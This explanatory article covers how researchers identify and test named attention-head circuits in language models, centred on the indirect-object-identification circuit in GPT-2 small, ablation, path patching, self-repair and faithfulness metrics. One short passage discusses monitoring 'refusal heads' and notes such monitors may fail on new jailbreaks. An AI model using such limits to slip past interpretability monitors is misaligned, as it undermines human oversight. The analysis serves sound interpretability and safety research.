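# How far named attention-head circuits can be relied on to explain what language models do

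## What attention heads and circuits are, and what a named circuit claims

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. Much of this work on language models concerns attention heads, small units that copy information from earlier words of a text to later ones. Since 2021 researchers have named some of these heads, such as "induction head" and "name mover head", and have also named circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a recognisable task. Each name comes with a description of what the head or circuit does, usually based on experiments with a few models and a narrow family of prompts. People then use the description to explain behaviour on other prompts and in other models, including behaviour that matters for safety, such as refusing a harmful request. Whether the description still holds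 in those cases has to be tested separately.

### From text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often whole words and sometimes fragments. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model in which researchers found several of the best-known named heads, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144, and its vectors are 768 numbers long. Each layer also contains an MLP, a block that transforms the vector at each token position without moving information between positions.

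Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, but everything one component passes to a later one travels through it, and information stays there until some component deletes it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding 1 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. If one token's logit exceeds another's by *d*, the model gives it *e*^*d* times the probability.

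An attention head has two jobs: it selects positions to read from, and it transforms what it reads there. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream vector at position $j$. Leaving out a scaling constant, the head adds this to position $i$:

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j\right)$$

The QK matrix gives every pair of positions a score, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. These weights determine how much each position contributes to the head's output, and the OV matrix determines what the vector at that position contributes. In GPT-2 small, each matrix has an inner width of only 64, so a single head reads from and writes to a small part of the residual stream.

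The two jobs are separable, and Elhage and colleagues found that this causes an odd failure in models with a single layer. One head may raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK matrix makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV matrix makes an attended "keep" raise the probability of "mind" and "bay". The OV matrix has the same effect whichever preposition is attending, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

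With two layers, a head in the second can use the output of heads in the first. The standard example is the induction circuit. At each position, a previous token head in an early layer records which token came just before. An induction head in a later layer then attends to positions where the recorded token matches the current one, and copies the token it finds there. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a text about Mr Dursley, a name that the model receives as "D", "urs" and "ley". When "Mr D" appears again, the induction head attends to the earlier "urs" and predicts it again. Elhage and colleagues also tested their heads on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places.

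A circuit is the part of a model responsible for some behaviour. Formally, it is a subgraph of a graph whose nodes are the model's components and whose edges are the flows of information between them. Most of the well-known named circuits consist only of attention heads. They leave out the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the best-known circuit of this kind in *Interpretability in the Wild*, leaving the MLPs running. When they knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

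### Taking a head out, or swapping its output

Their task was indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences of this type, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

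The logit difference is a useful measure because a component that only promotes names in general raises both names' logits equally and so doesn't change it. It also suits a model that adds its components' outputs together. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name. This component contributes 1 to the logit difference whatever the other components do, but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on how probable "Mary" already was.

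Researchers test whether a head matters by ablating it, which means overwriting its output and measuring the change in the logit difference. The replacement can be zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the head's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation and preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a set of reference prompts. What mean ablation removes depends on the reference set. They averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which preserved the information that a name stands at a given position but removed the information about which name it was and that it had occurred before.

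A counterfactual ablation replaces the head's output with its output from a run on one particular other prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such prompt pairs over zero or mean ablation because they allow precise comparisons. They also note that swapping between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will reveal components that handle the person but miss any that handle "the answer is a country", since that is the same in both prompts.

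Moving outputs between prompts is called activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The model first processes a clean prompt while the researcher stores its activations. It then processes a corrupted prompt, here the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, so that the right answer becomes "John". Finally, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one head's output with that head's stored output from the clean run. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

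| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 15.0 | 11.5 | +3.5 |
| Corrupted prompt | 11.9 | 14.9 | −3.0 |
| Corrupted prompt, one head patched | 12.9 | 14.6 | −1.7 |

The patch has moved the difference by 1.3. Zhang and Nanda divide this by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, 6.5, and get a normalised effect of 0.2, so this one head restores a fifth of the clean behaviour. "John" is still the top answer, so a researcher who checked only the top answer would have concluded that the head does nothing.

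Researchers can also patch corrupted activations into a clean run, and the two directions can give different results. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the clean ones. Suppose a late head works only if two earlier heads both supply correct input. Restoring one earlier head has no effect, because the other is still wrong, but breaking either one ruins the answer. If correct input from either earlier head is enough, restoring one works and breaking one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda show that, in both cases, a researcher who patches one component at a time in the unsuitable direction finds only the late head and misses both earlier ones.

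### The named heads

Elhage and colleagues described previous token and induction heads in a small model without MLPs. Wang and colleagues added name mover, S-inhibition and duplicate token heads. The "S" stands for the subject of the sentence, which is the name that occurs twice. The other four names in the table date from 2023 and 2024.

| Head | Described role | Model in which the role was first worked out |
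|---|---|---|
| Name mover | Attends from the end of the prompt to an earlier name and raises that name's logit | GPT-2 small |
| S-inhibition | Steers the name movers away from the repeated name | GPT-2 small |
| Duplicate token | Attends from a token to its earlier occurrence and signals the repetition | GPT-2 small |
| Previous token | Records at each position which token came before | Two-layer attention-only model |
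| Induction | Finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it | Two-layer attention-only model |
| Copy suppression | Lowers the logit of a token that the model already favours and that occurs earlier in the text | GPT-2 small |
| Successor | Raises the next item of an ordered series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" | GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models |
| Retrieval | Copies the relevant passage of a long prompt into the answer | Long-context models of several families, including Llama 2 |
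| Function vector | Carries a compact representation of the task that a few worked examples demonstrate | GPT-J |

The evidence behind these rows is uneven. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues checked that the heads put most of their attention on the right name (0.59 on average), then tested the copying separately. They took the residual stream at a name and applied the head's OV matrix as though the head had attended to nothing else. The name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They tested the duplicate token heads less thoroughly. They call the validation partial and list checks they skipped for lack of time.

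That seems to matter when someone reassigns the labels. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) recomputed scores for the heads of GPT-2 small and replaced one of the three original duplicate token heads with a higher-scoring one.

A head can also fit a label without always doing what the label describes. The IOI circuit contains two heads that pass the standard tests for induction heads, attending to the right position and copying on repeated random tokens. In the circuit, though, their output signals where the repeated name first appeared. Wang and colleagues say that this differs from the function originally described for induction heads, and that they did not investigate how it works.

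### Several claims under one name

Take head 9.9 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), one of the three name movers. Somebody who explains a piece of behaviour by saying "9.9 is a name mover head" could have any of these in mind:

- The head matters for the answer on the prompts that researchers tested.
- It matters because it attends to a name and raises that name's logit.
- It does the same on other kinds of prompt.
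- It does nothing else of importance.
- Other models have heads that do the same thing.

These are logically independent enough that evidence for one can leave the next wide open.

Ablation and patching give direct evidence about whether the head matters, but the result depends on what replaces its activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual evidence for a circuit as a finding that ablating it changes the model's behaviour on the evaluated prompts. This shows the effect of one intervention, but not that the behaviour has a unique location.

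Showing that a component affects a model's output does not establish how it works. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this difference between causal relevance and causal role with an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream, so the first result alone was misleading about what the region does. Their paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, proposes stating the operation that a component supposedly performs, then deriving which downstream quantities should change under an intervention and which should not. The copying test on the name movers is closer to this kind of evidence than a drop in logit difference, which a head could cause in many ways.

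Heimersheim and Nanda state that activation patching supports no claims about behaviour outside the prompt distribution used. Studying the weights partly avoids this limit, because they are the same for every input. Yamagiwa and colleagues compare heads this way. However, weights show what a head would copy if it attended to a given position, but not how often it does so in ordinary text.

The claim that a head does nothing else of importance is the hardest to establish, because it covers everything the head might do. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with circuit size. One example is enough to certify that some circuit of at most a given size suffices, but certifying that no smaller circuit does requires ruling out every smaller one, and the total work is the sum of the work for each. Similarly, one clear example of a second important function refutes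 the claim about a head, but no finite set of prompts can fully prove it. A researcher can instead sample widely and report how much of the head's activity the description covers, which is a weaker but more useful claim.

It is not obvious what would count as another model having the same circuit. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) devotes a section to this problem. Two models could use different heads to carry out the same algorithm, and Hu and colleagues think the algorithm is often more stable than the heads. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads acting directly on the logits, but some of them did not attend to the two names at all. Rai and colleagues note that if circuits do not recur, researchers will have to repeat the work for each model and each task.

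Some researchers now want papers to list their evidence item by item. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for circuit explanations that includes sufficiency, necessity, held-out data, comparison with null baselines and stability across random seeds. A toy explanation of an IOI circuit passed most of the checklist but failed on stability because it included no check of multiple initialisations or of how the search broke ties.

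One or two of these claims are rarely enough to explain a behaviour such as refusal. Joshi and colleagues work through this example. If a researcher can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may play no part in producing it. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, then the intervention works under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals.

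Suppose a developer wants to monitor a named group of "refusal heads" and treat unusual activity there as a warning. The readings have a definite meaning only if the heads affect refusal in the way described. The heads also have to keep working that way on new jailbreaks, because attackers will look for inputs unlike the test prompts. If the heads also serve ordinary tasks, harmless text will set off false alarms. When the developer trains the next version of the model, someone has to check whether it has the same heads, or any similar enough to share the name.

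## Ablation tests on the prompts where a circuit was found

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is the natural test case because Wang and colleagues traced it head by head and also tried to show that their own account was incomplete. They did nearly all of this on one family of prompts, built from 15 sentence templates with the two names in either order. They filled the templates from a list of 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. GPT-2 small scores the right name higher than the wrong one on 99.3% of the resulting sentences.

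An algorithm with three steps is enough to do the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry this out, and they sort those heads into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What the heads do in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that "John" came just before |
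| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
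| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until someone ablates the name movers |

### One sentence through the circuit

In the earlier example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the previous token heads act at "went", where they record that the preceding word was "John". At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", and the induction heads attend to "went", which they find using the record left there. Both routes add information at the second "John" about whether the name has occurred before and where.

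At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John" and copy the signal across. Their output feeds into the name movers' queries, the vectors computed at the current position that determine which earlier positions a head attends to. As a result, the name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it into the logits. The negative name movers partly cancel this by lowering the logit for "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model avoid being confidently wrong.

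The S-inhibition signal could identify the name to avoid ("not John") or the location to avoid ("not the name that many words back"). To separate these possibilities, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with output from sentences altered so that the name, the location or both were wrong. The table gives the logit difference after each replacement.

| Name signal | Location signal correct | Location signal inverted |
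|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random other name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits all six numbers fairly well. Let $p$ be 1 for a correct location signal and −1 for an inverted one, and let $t$ be 1, 0 or −1 for a correct, random or inverted name signal. Then

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t,$$

with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference. Location matters more than the name does. It also seems to be relative location, since a longer opening to the sentence, with the same distance between the two "Johns", changed nothing.

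When both signals from the S-inhibition heads point to the wrong name, the model's output favors "John" almost as strongly as it normally favors "Mary". This is some of the best evidence in the paper because it shows what these heads transmit, not just that they matter.

### Finding the heads by path patching

An ordinary ablation of an early head changes the input of every later component, so it can't distinguish a head that acts on the output directly from one that acts through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for this purpose. The researcher chooses a sender (one head) and a receiver (the logits, or an input to some later head), and then proceeds as follows:

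1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on the same sentence with three unrelated names, storing all activations from both runs.
2. Run the IOI sentence again. Give the sender its output from the three-name sentence, and hold every other head at its original output. The MLPs recompute as usual.
3. Record what now arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the IOI sentence once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value and letting everything after it recompute.

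The change in logit difference in the last run, averaged over more than 200 sentence pairs, measures how much the direct path from sender to receiver matters. Freezing the other heads in step 2 prevents any effect from travelling through them.

Wang and colleagues started with the logits as receiver. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They called the first three heads name movers and the other two negative name movers. With the name movers' queries as receiver, they found the four S-inhibition heads. Tracing back from those, they found two duplicate token heads and two induction heads, and then the previous token heads that the induction heads depend on. They also included heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 because these affect where the S-inhibition heads attend. These three had less clean attention patterns, and they call them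 "fuzzy" versions of duplicate token and induction heads.

Path patching finds the connections in the circuit. Researchers named the heads afterwards by looking at where each one attends and running checks suited to its suspected role. A labelling mistake would therefore not change the list of 26 heads. The list may also be incomplete even if the heads on it are described well.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

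Wang and colleagues wanted to test the list as a whole. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference on the IOI prompts when only the heads in the circuit $C$ run normally and the rest are mean-ablated. For the full model $M$, $F(M) = 3.56$.

**Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit alone performs like the full model. The measure is

$$|F(M) - F(C)|,$$

and it should be small. Wang and colleagues report 0.46, which means that the circuit reaches 87% of the model's logit difference. This figure depends on how one does the ablation. Even the paper's own appendix, in its list of minimality tests, starts from 2.62 for the intact circuit, which would be 74%.

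Faithfulness can't detect a missing spare part. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms and either one is sufficient. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful, although the model uses both. **Completeness** is meant to catch this. It requires that for every subset $K$ of the circuit's heads,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

be small, where $\setminus K$ means "with the heads in $K$ also ablated". In the example, removing the one known mechanism would leave the circuit with nothing while the model carried on, and the score would be large.

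A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a few. The scores were all small when they chose $K$, the set of heads to remove, at random or removed one whole class of heads at a time. When they built $K$ one head at a time to make the score as large as they could, it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference on the task. After removals like these, the circuit no longer predicts what the model does. One of the sets consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Wang and colleagues could not find what such sets had in common, so they could not identify which part of the explanation was missing.

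**Minimality** asks whether the circuit contains heads that it doesn't need. A head $v$ passes if there is at least one subset $K$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large, so that removing $v$ makes a clear difference once the heads in $K$ are gone. All 26 heads passed, in the sense that each changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

Minimality is a much easier test to pass than completeness, because it needs only one favourable subset, while completeness has to hold for every subset. The threshold is also low. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 pass because, after all the name movers and negative name movers are removed, removing either one lowers the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. The score also ignores whether removing a head hurts or helps performance. Name mover 9.6, which is supposed to supply the answer, passes even though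 removing it after the other two name movers raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

Wang and colleagues also tried a "naive" circuit of 13 heads: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, and two each of the induction and duplicate token heads. By faithfulness alone, this circuit is a better explanation than the one with twice as many heads, because its distance from the full model was 0.1, against 0.46 for the larger circuit.

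This is probably because the naive circuit's errors largely cancel. In the minimality list, removing both negative name movers takes the circuit from 2.62 to 4.07, and removing fuzzy induction head 5.9 as well brings it back down to 3.33. The naive circuit omits heads of both kinds. It also omits all eight backup heads, but these contribute little while the name movers are running. The completeness test exposed the naive circuit much more easily, since removing random heads or a single class of heads was enough. Under the deliberate search for bad cases, though, both circuits had similarly large scores.

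### Backup name movers

In the original tests, removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, which was surprising because these heads write the answer.

When Wang and colleagues repeated path patching on the damaged model, other heads had taken over. They called the eight with the largest effects "backup name movers", leaving out heads they had already classified and any below a 2% cut-off that they describe as arbitrary. In the undamaged model, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one prefers the wrong name, and one attends to the wrong name's second occurrence. In the damaged model, the negative name movers opposed the answer less, and one of them, head 10.7, began to support it.

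Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used their own prompts to measure again how the backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the combined direct contribution of the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise was limiting the drop, they removed the name movers while holding the backups at their normal output. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups do make up for part of the loss.

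A backup of this kind is hard to find in advance. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head on every per-head measurement of the intact model. They instead ablate each head twice, first with the name movers present and then without them, and rank heads by how much larger the effect is the second time. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, this method scored 0.94 at picking out the eight known backups, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Ablating twice requires already knowing which heads to remove, in this case the name movers.

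The incompleteness score for removing the three name movers was 0.47 for the circuit without backups and 0.30 with the documented backups. With eight heads chosen by the new ranking, it was 0.24, which suggests that the original list of backups is not the best one. A cruder ranking, which selected heads with large effects in the damaged model, lowered the score further, to 0.18. But knocking out the heads it chose resembled knocking out the documented backups much less closely. A low incompleteness score is therefore not enough to show that the right heads have been found.

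### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, which favors redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same sort of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, although dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

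One study of whole attention layers, using 1,209 factual prompts, compared two measures of importance. A layer's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the logits when everything else stays fixed. Its *total effect* is the change in the logits when the layer is ablated and later components can respond. For most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later components, which would make the total effect larger. A later attention layer increased its contribution, and late MLPs that had been suppressing the favoured answer suppressed it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost contribution.

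Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that this also happens to single heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair for the same head varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the prediction improved after the ablation.

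Part of the effect comes from rescaling rather than from spare heads. Before computing logits, the model divides the final residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a useful head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components grow. If the right token's logit is 15, a 2% smaller divisor adds about 0.3, which would account for all the repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling explains perhaps 30% of self-repair, but they warn against treating the figure as precise.

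*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the sources of repair for retrieval heads, which copy passages from a long prompt. Ablating ten of these heads in GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from other heads and MLPs contributing more. The rest came from rescaling and from copy suppression heads suppressing less. Repair also appeared when the retrieval heads kept running with coarsely rounded weights, so ablation isn't its only cause.

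Does a backup switch on when something breaks? Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it doesn't. In their view, the compensating component responds to the upstream signal all the time, and an ablation merely reveals this. They adjusted the signal in an important component gradually, on a scale $\lambda$ where 1 is its normal value, 0 is neutral, and −1 is its value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer. If a downstream component switched on after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. They found roughly straight lines:

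$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here $E_r$ is the contribution of downstream component $r$, and $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. When $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens, which looks like repair. In four models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 downstream components had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. On the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the method could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

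The scale also shows why ablations are hard to compare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a component has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on a false one, so the neutral point is 4. Setting the component to 4 would remove the signal, but setting it to zero moves it twice as far from neutral as the false statement does, in the same direction. On another pair of prompts, zero could fall at a different point on the scale, so choosing zero ablation doesn't fix the size of the disturbance.

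This account fits Gong and colleagues' measurements better than the word "dormant" suggests, because the backups were already contributing 0.57 before any name movers were removed, and their response grew gradually as more were removed. The IOI evidence is still thin, since three of the ten heads didn't fit and Ahmad and colleagues did most of their work on a single true-or-false task. Rushing and Nanda also give a reason to doubt the label "backup". On more general text, they saw backup name movers moving names with nothing ablated, so these may be ordinary name-moving heads that do little on the IOI prompts.

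### Reading "necessary" and "unnecessary" from an ablation

Because of self-repair, a small drop after ablation may mean that the head is irrelevant, or that it contributes a lot but other components can replace it. For example, ablating the three name movers together causes only a 5% drop, although they are the main source of the answer in the intact run. Rushing and Nanda see no clear answer to what the "true effect" of a component is if it has a large direct effect but perfect repair. Such a component can fairly be described as unnecessary on these prompts, given what else is available, but it is still involved in producing the answer.

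Large drops in performance are also ambiguous, as with the zebra finches. An ablation can put the model into a state that no input would produce, and later components may then behave erratically. This is one reason to prefer replacing a head's output with its output on a similar prompt, as path patching does. But even with a well-chosen replacement, other heads can compensate if the researcher lets them recompute their outputs.

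Rushing and Nanda don't think self-repair ruins circuit discovery. Finding a circuit only requires separating important heads from unimportant ones, and a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair will seldom change which heads are picked out. That seems right for the most important heads, but it is less reassuring for borderline heads, or for narrow sets of prompts where repair is almost complete, like the IOI prompts. The problem probably also varies by class of head. Rushing and Nanda mention, as an informal observation, that previous token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair, so ablation may be easier to interpret for them than for name movers.

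### The prompts GPT-2 small gets wrong

We might expect a good explanation of how a model does a task to help explain its failures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts, and it failed 61 of them. Most of the failures came from prompts where the object given was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts (93.3%), but on only 7.5% of the prompts with the other seven objects. The failure rate for "the keys" was at least 75% in each of five random samples of prompts.

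They then looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that re-expresses a residual stream vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large catalogue, here 24,576. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labelled "cryptographic keys". Removing it from the residual stream slightly reduced accuracy on the "keys" prompts, from 6.7% to 4.4%, which counts against the explanation that the model confuses door keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names. The feature was also the strongest in only one of the five samples. It seems to respond to the word "keys" without causing the failures, although several features together, or an earlier layer, might still be responsible.

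Moghadasi and Ghaderi are mistaken to treat their overall accuracy of 79.7% as agreeing with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported, because the two studies measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted how often "Mary" had a higher score than "John". Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write and counted any first word other than "Mary" as a failure. A model that continued "gave the keys to" with "the" would fail their test even if it scored "Mary" far above "John". Even on the original prompts, the right name had an average probability of only 49%, which left about half the probability for other words.

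The circuit explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John". It wasn't designed to explain why the model predicts a name at all, and both the logit difference and mean ablation over three-name sentences largely exclude that question. So the circuit could be correct and still account for none of the "keys" failures. The audit can't settle this because it didn't measure the logit difference or the circuit's heads on those 45 prompts. The circuit is more useful for explaining failures to choose the right name. Because it relies on detecting the repeated name, Wang and colleagues tried prompts that repeat both names, and the model preferred the wrong name much more often.

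The same results limit the circuit's practical use. An engineer who deleted the three heads that write the answer, hoping to stop GPT-2 small from completing these sentences, would find the behaviour almost intact. Deleting the backups as well would do far more damage. Gong and colleagues found that removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects, which ablating the heads one at a time would not have revealed.

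## Repeating the tests with other measuring choices

The 87% faithfulness score for the IOI circuit comes from one of several reasonable ways of running the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tried others on the same circuit and got widely different scores, some above 100% and some below zero.

### Six choices behind one score

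Miller and colleagues list six decisions that go into any test of this kind.

| Decision | Original IOI test | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | Attention heads | Layers, neurons, or a head's query, key and value inputs |
| What to cut | A head's whole output | One connection (an "edge") between two components, or one path from input to output |
| What to put in its place | An average over three-name sentences | Zero, random noise, or the output from one other prompt |
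| Where to cut | Every token position except those the circuit specifies | Every position, whatever the circuit specifies |
| Which run to alter | The normal prompt, with ablated values put in | A corrupted prompt, with normal values put in |
| Which components to alter | Everything outside the circuit | The circuit itself |

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six decisions.

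The IOI circuit specifies particular connections at particular positions, so the closest test of it ablates every other connection and treats each position separately. The median score in that test was well over 100%, which means the circuit exaggerated the model's preference for "Mary" when it is supposed to reproduce it. The exaggeration presumably arises because the test removes connections that normally work against the answer. Scores fell when Miller and colleagues used output from single three-name sentences instead of averages, although the difference was not statistically significant when they ablated connections. Scores also fell when they allowed ablation at every position.

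Some of the other influences on the score are harder to justify. The circuit scored higher when the right name came second in the sentence than when it came first. The score also rose steadily with the number of sentences in the reference average, a number with no obvious connection to how GPT-2 small picks a name.

Two other published circuits were just as sensitive. One completes parameter names in Python documentation, in a four-layer model without MLPs. Under edge ablation, it was much more accurate when the replacements were averages than when they were outputs from other prompts. Its accuracy also dropped when the test restricted it to its stated token positions, which suggests that important computation happens at positions its description leaves out. The other circuit, in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Ablating the whole model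 with averages leaves accuracy at about 33%, which is chance. Ablating it with output from another athlete's prompt leaves accuracy at 0%, because the other athlete always plays a different sport and the replacement carries in that wrong answer. The original study was looking for where recall happens and never claimed to have the full mechanism, so this result doesn't refute it.

### Averaging the same numbers in two ways

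Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 4 and 2. We can average first and then divide:

$$\frac{(4+2)/2}{(4+1)/2} = \frac{3}{2.5} = 1.2$$

Or we can divide for each prompt and then average:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{4}{4} + \frac{2}{1}\right) = 1.5$$

Faithfulness can be calculated by averaging the logit differences across prompts and then dividing the circuit's average by the full model's, or by dividing on each prompt and then averaging the percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 4 and 2. Averaging first gives a faithfulness of 120%, and dividing first gives 150%. Averaging first weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference, so the prompt where the circuit is exactly right counts four times as much as the one where it is off by a factor of two. Wang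 and colleagues averaged first. On the real IOI prompts, Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages by dividing first.

Dividing first can produce extreme scores when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. If the model's difference is 0.01 on some prompt and the circuit's is 2, that prompt scores 20,000%. This is probably why a few IOI prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Averaging first avoids this problem but can hide large errors. If the model's difference is 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit's differences are 0 and 6, the circuit scores 100% even though it is far off on both. The IOI circuit has some of this trouble, since scores for the middle half of the prompts spread over as much as 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues want researchers to report the worst cases as well as the average, which seems clearly right for anyone who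 plans to use a circuit to explain individual outputs.

### Zero and mean ablation can pick out different circuits

Two kinds of ablation can disagree without either being mistaken. A clear example comes from models built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so that how the model works is known in advance. One such program outputs, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled model, one connection from the input to an attention head carries only token positions.

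Whether a connection that carries position information counts as part of the circuit depends on the ablation method. Zero ablation destroys that information and breaks the model, so the connection counts. Because the information for a given position is the same in every prompt, swapping in the value from another prompt changes nothing, and the connection is left out. An earlier benchmark scored three automated search methods that relied on swaps against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three fell short. Miller and colleagues changed the answer key to match the swaps and adapted two of the methods to work on edges, and all three then got perfect scores.

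The IOI task has a similar ambiguity. A circuit found by mean ablation over three-name sentences isn't meant to explain why the model predicts a name at all, so it can fail a zero-ablation test and still be right about how the model chooses between names. That defence doesn't cover results that depend on the size of the reference set or the order of averaging, because changing these doesn't change what the circuit is supposed to do.

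### Turning the circuit idea into hypothesis tests

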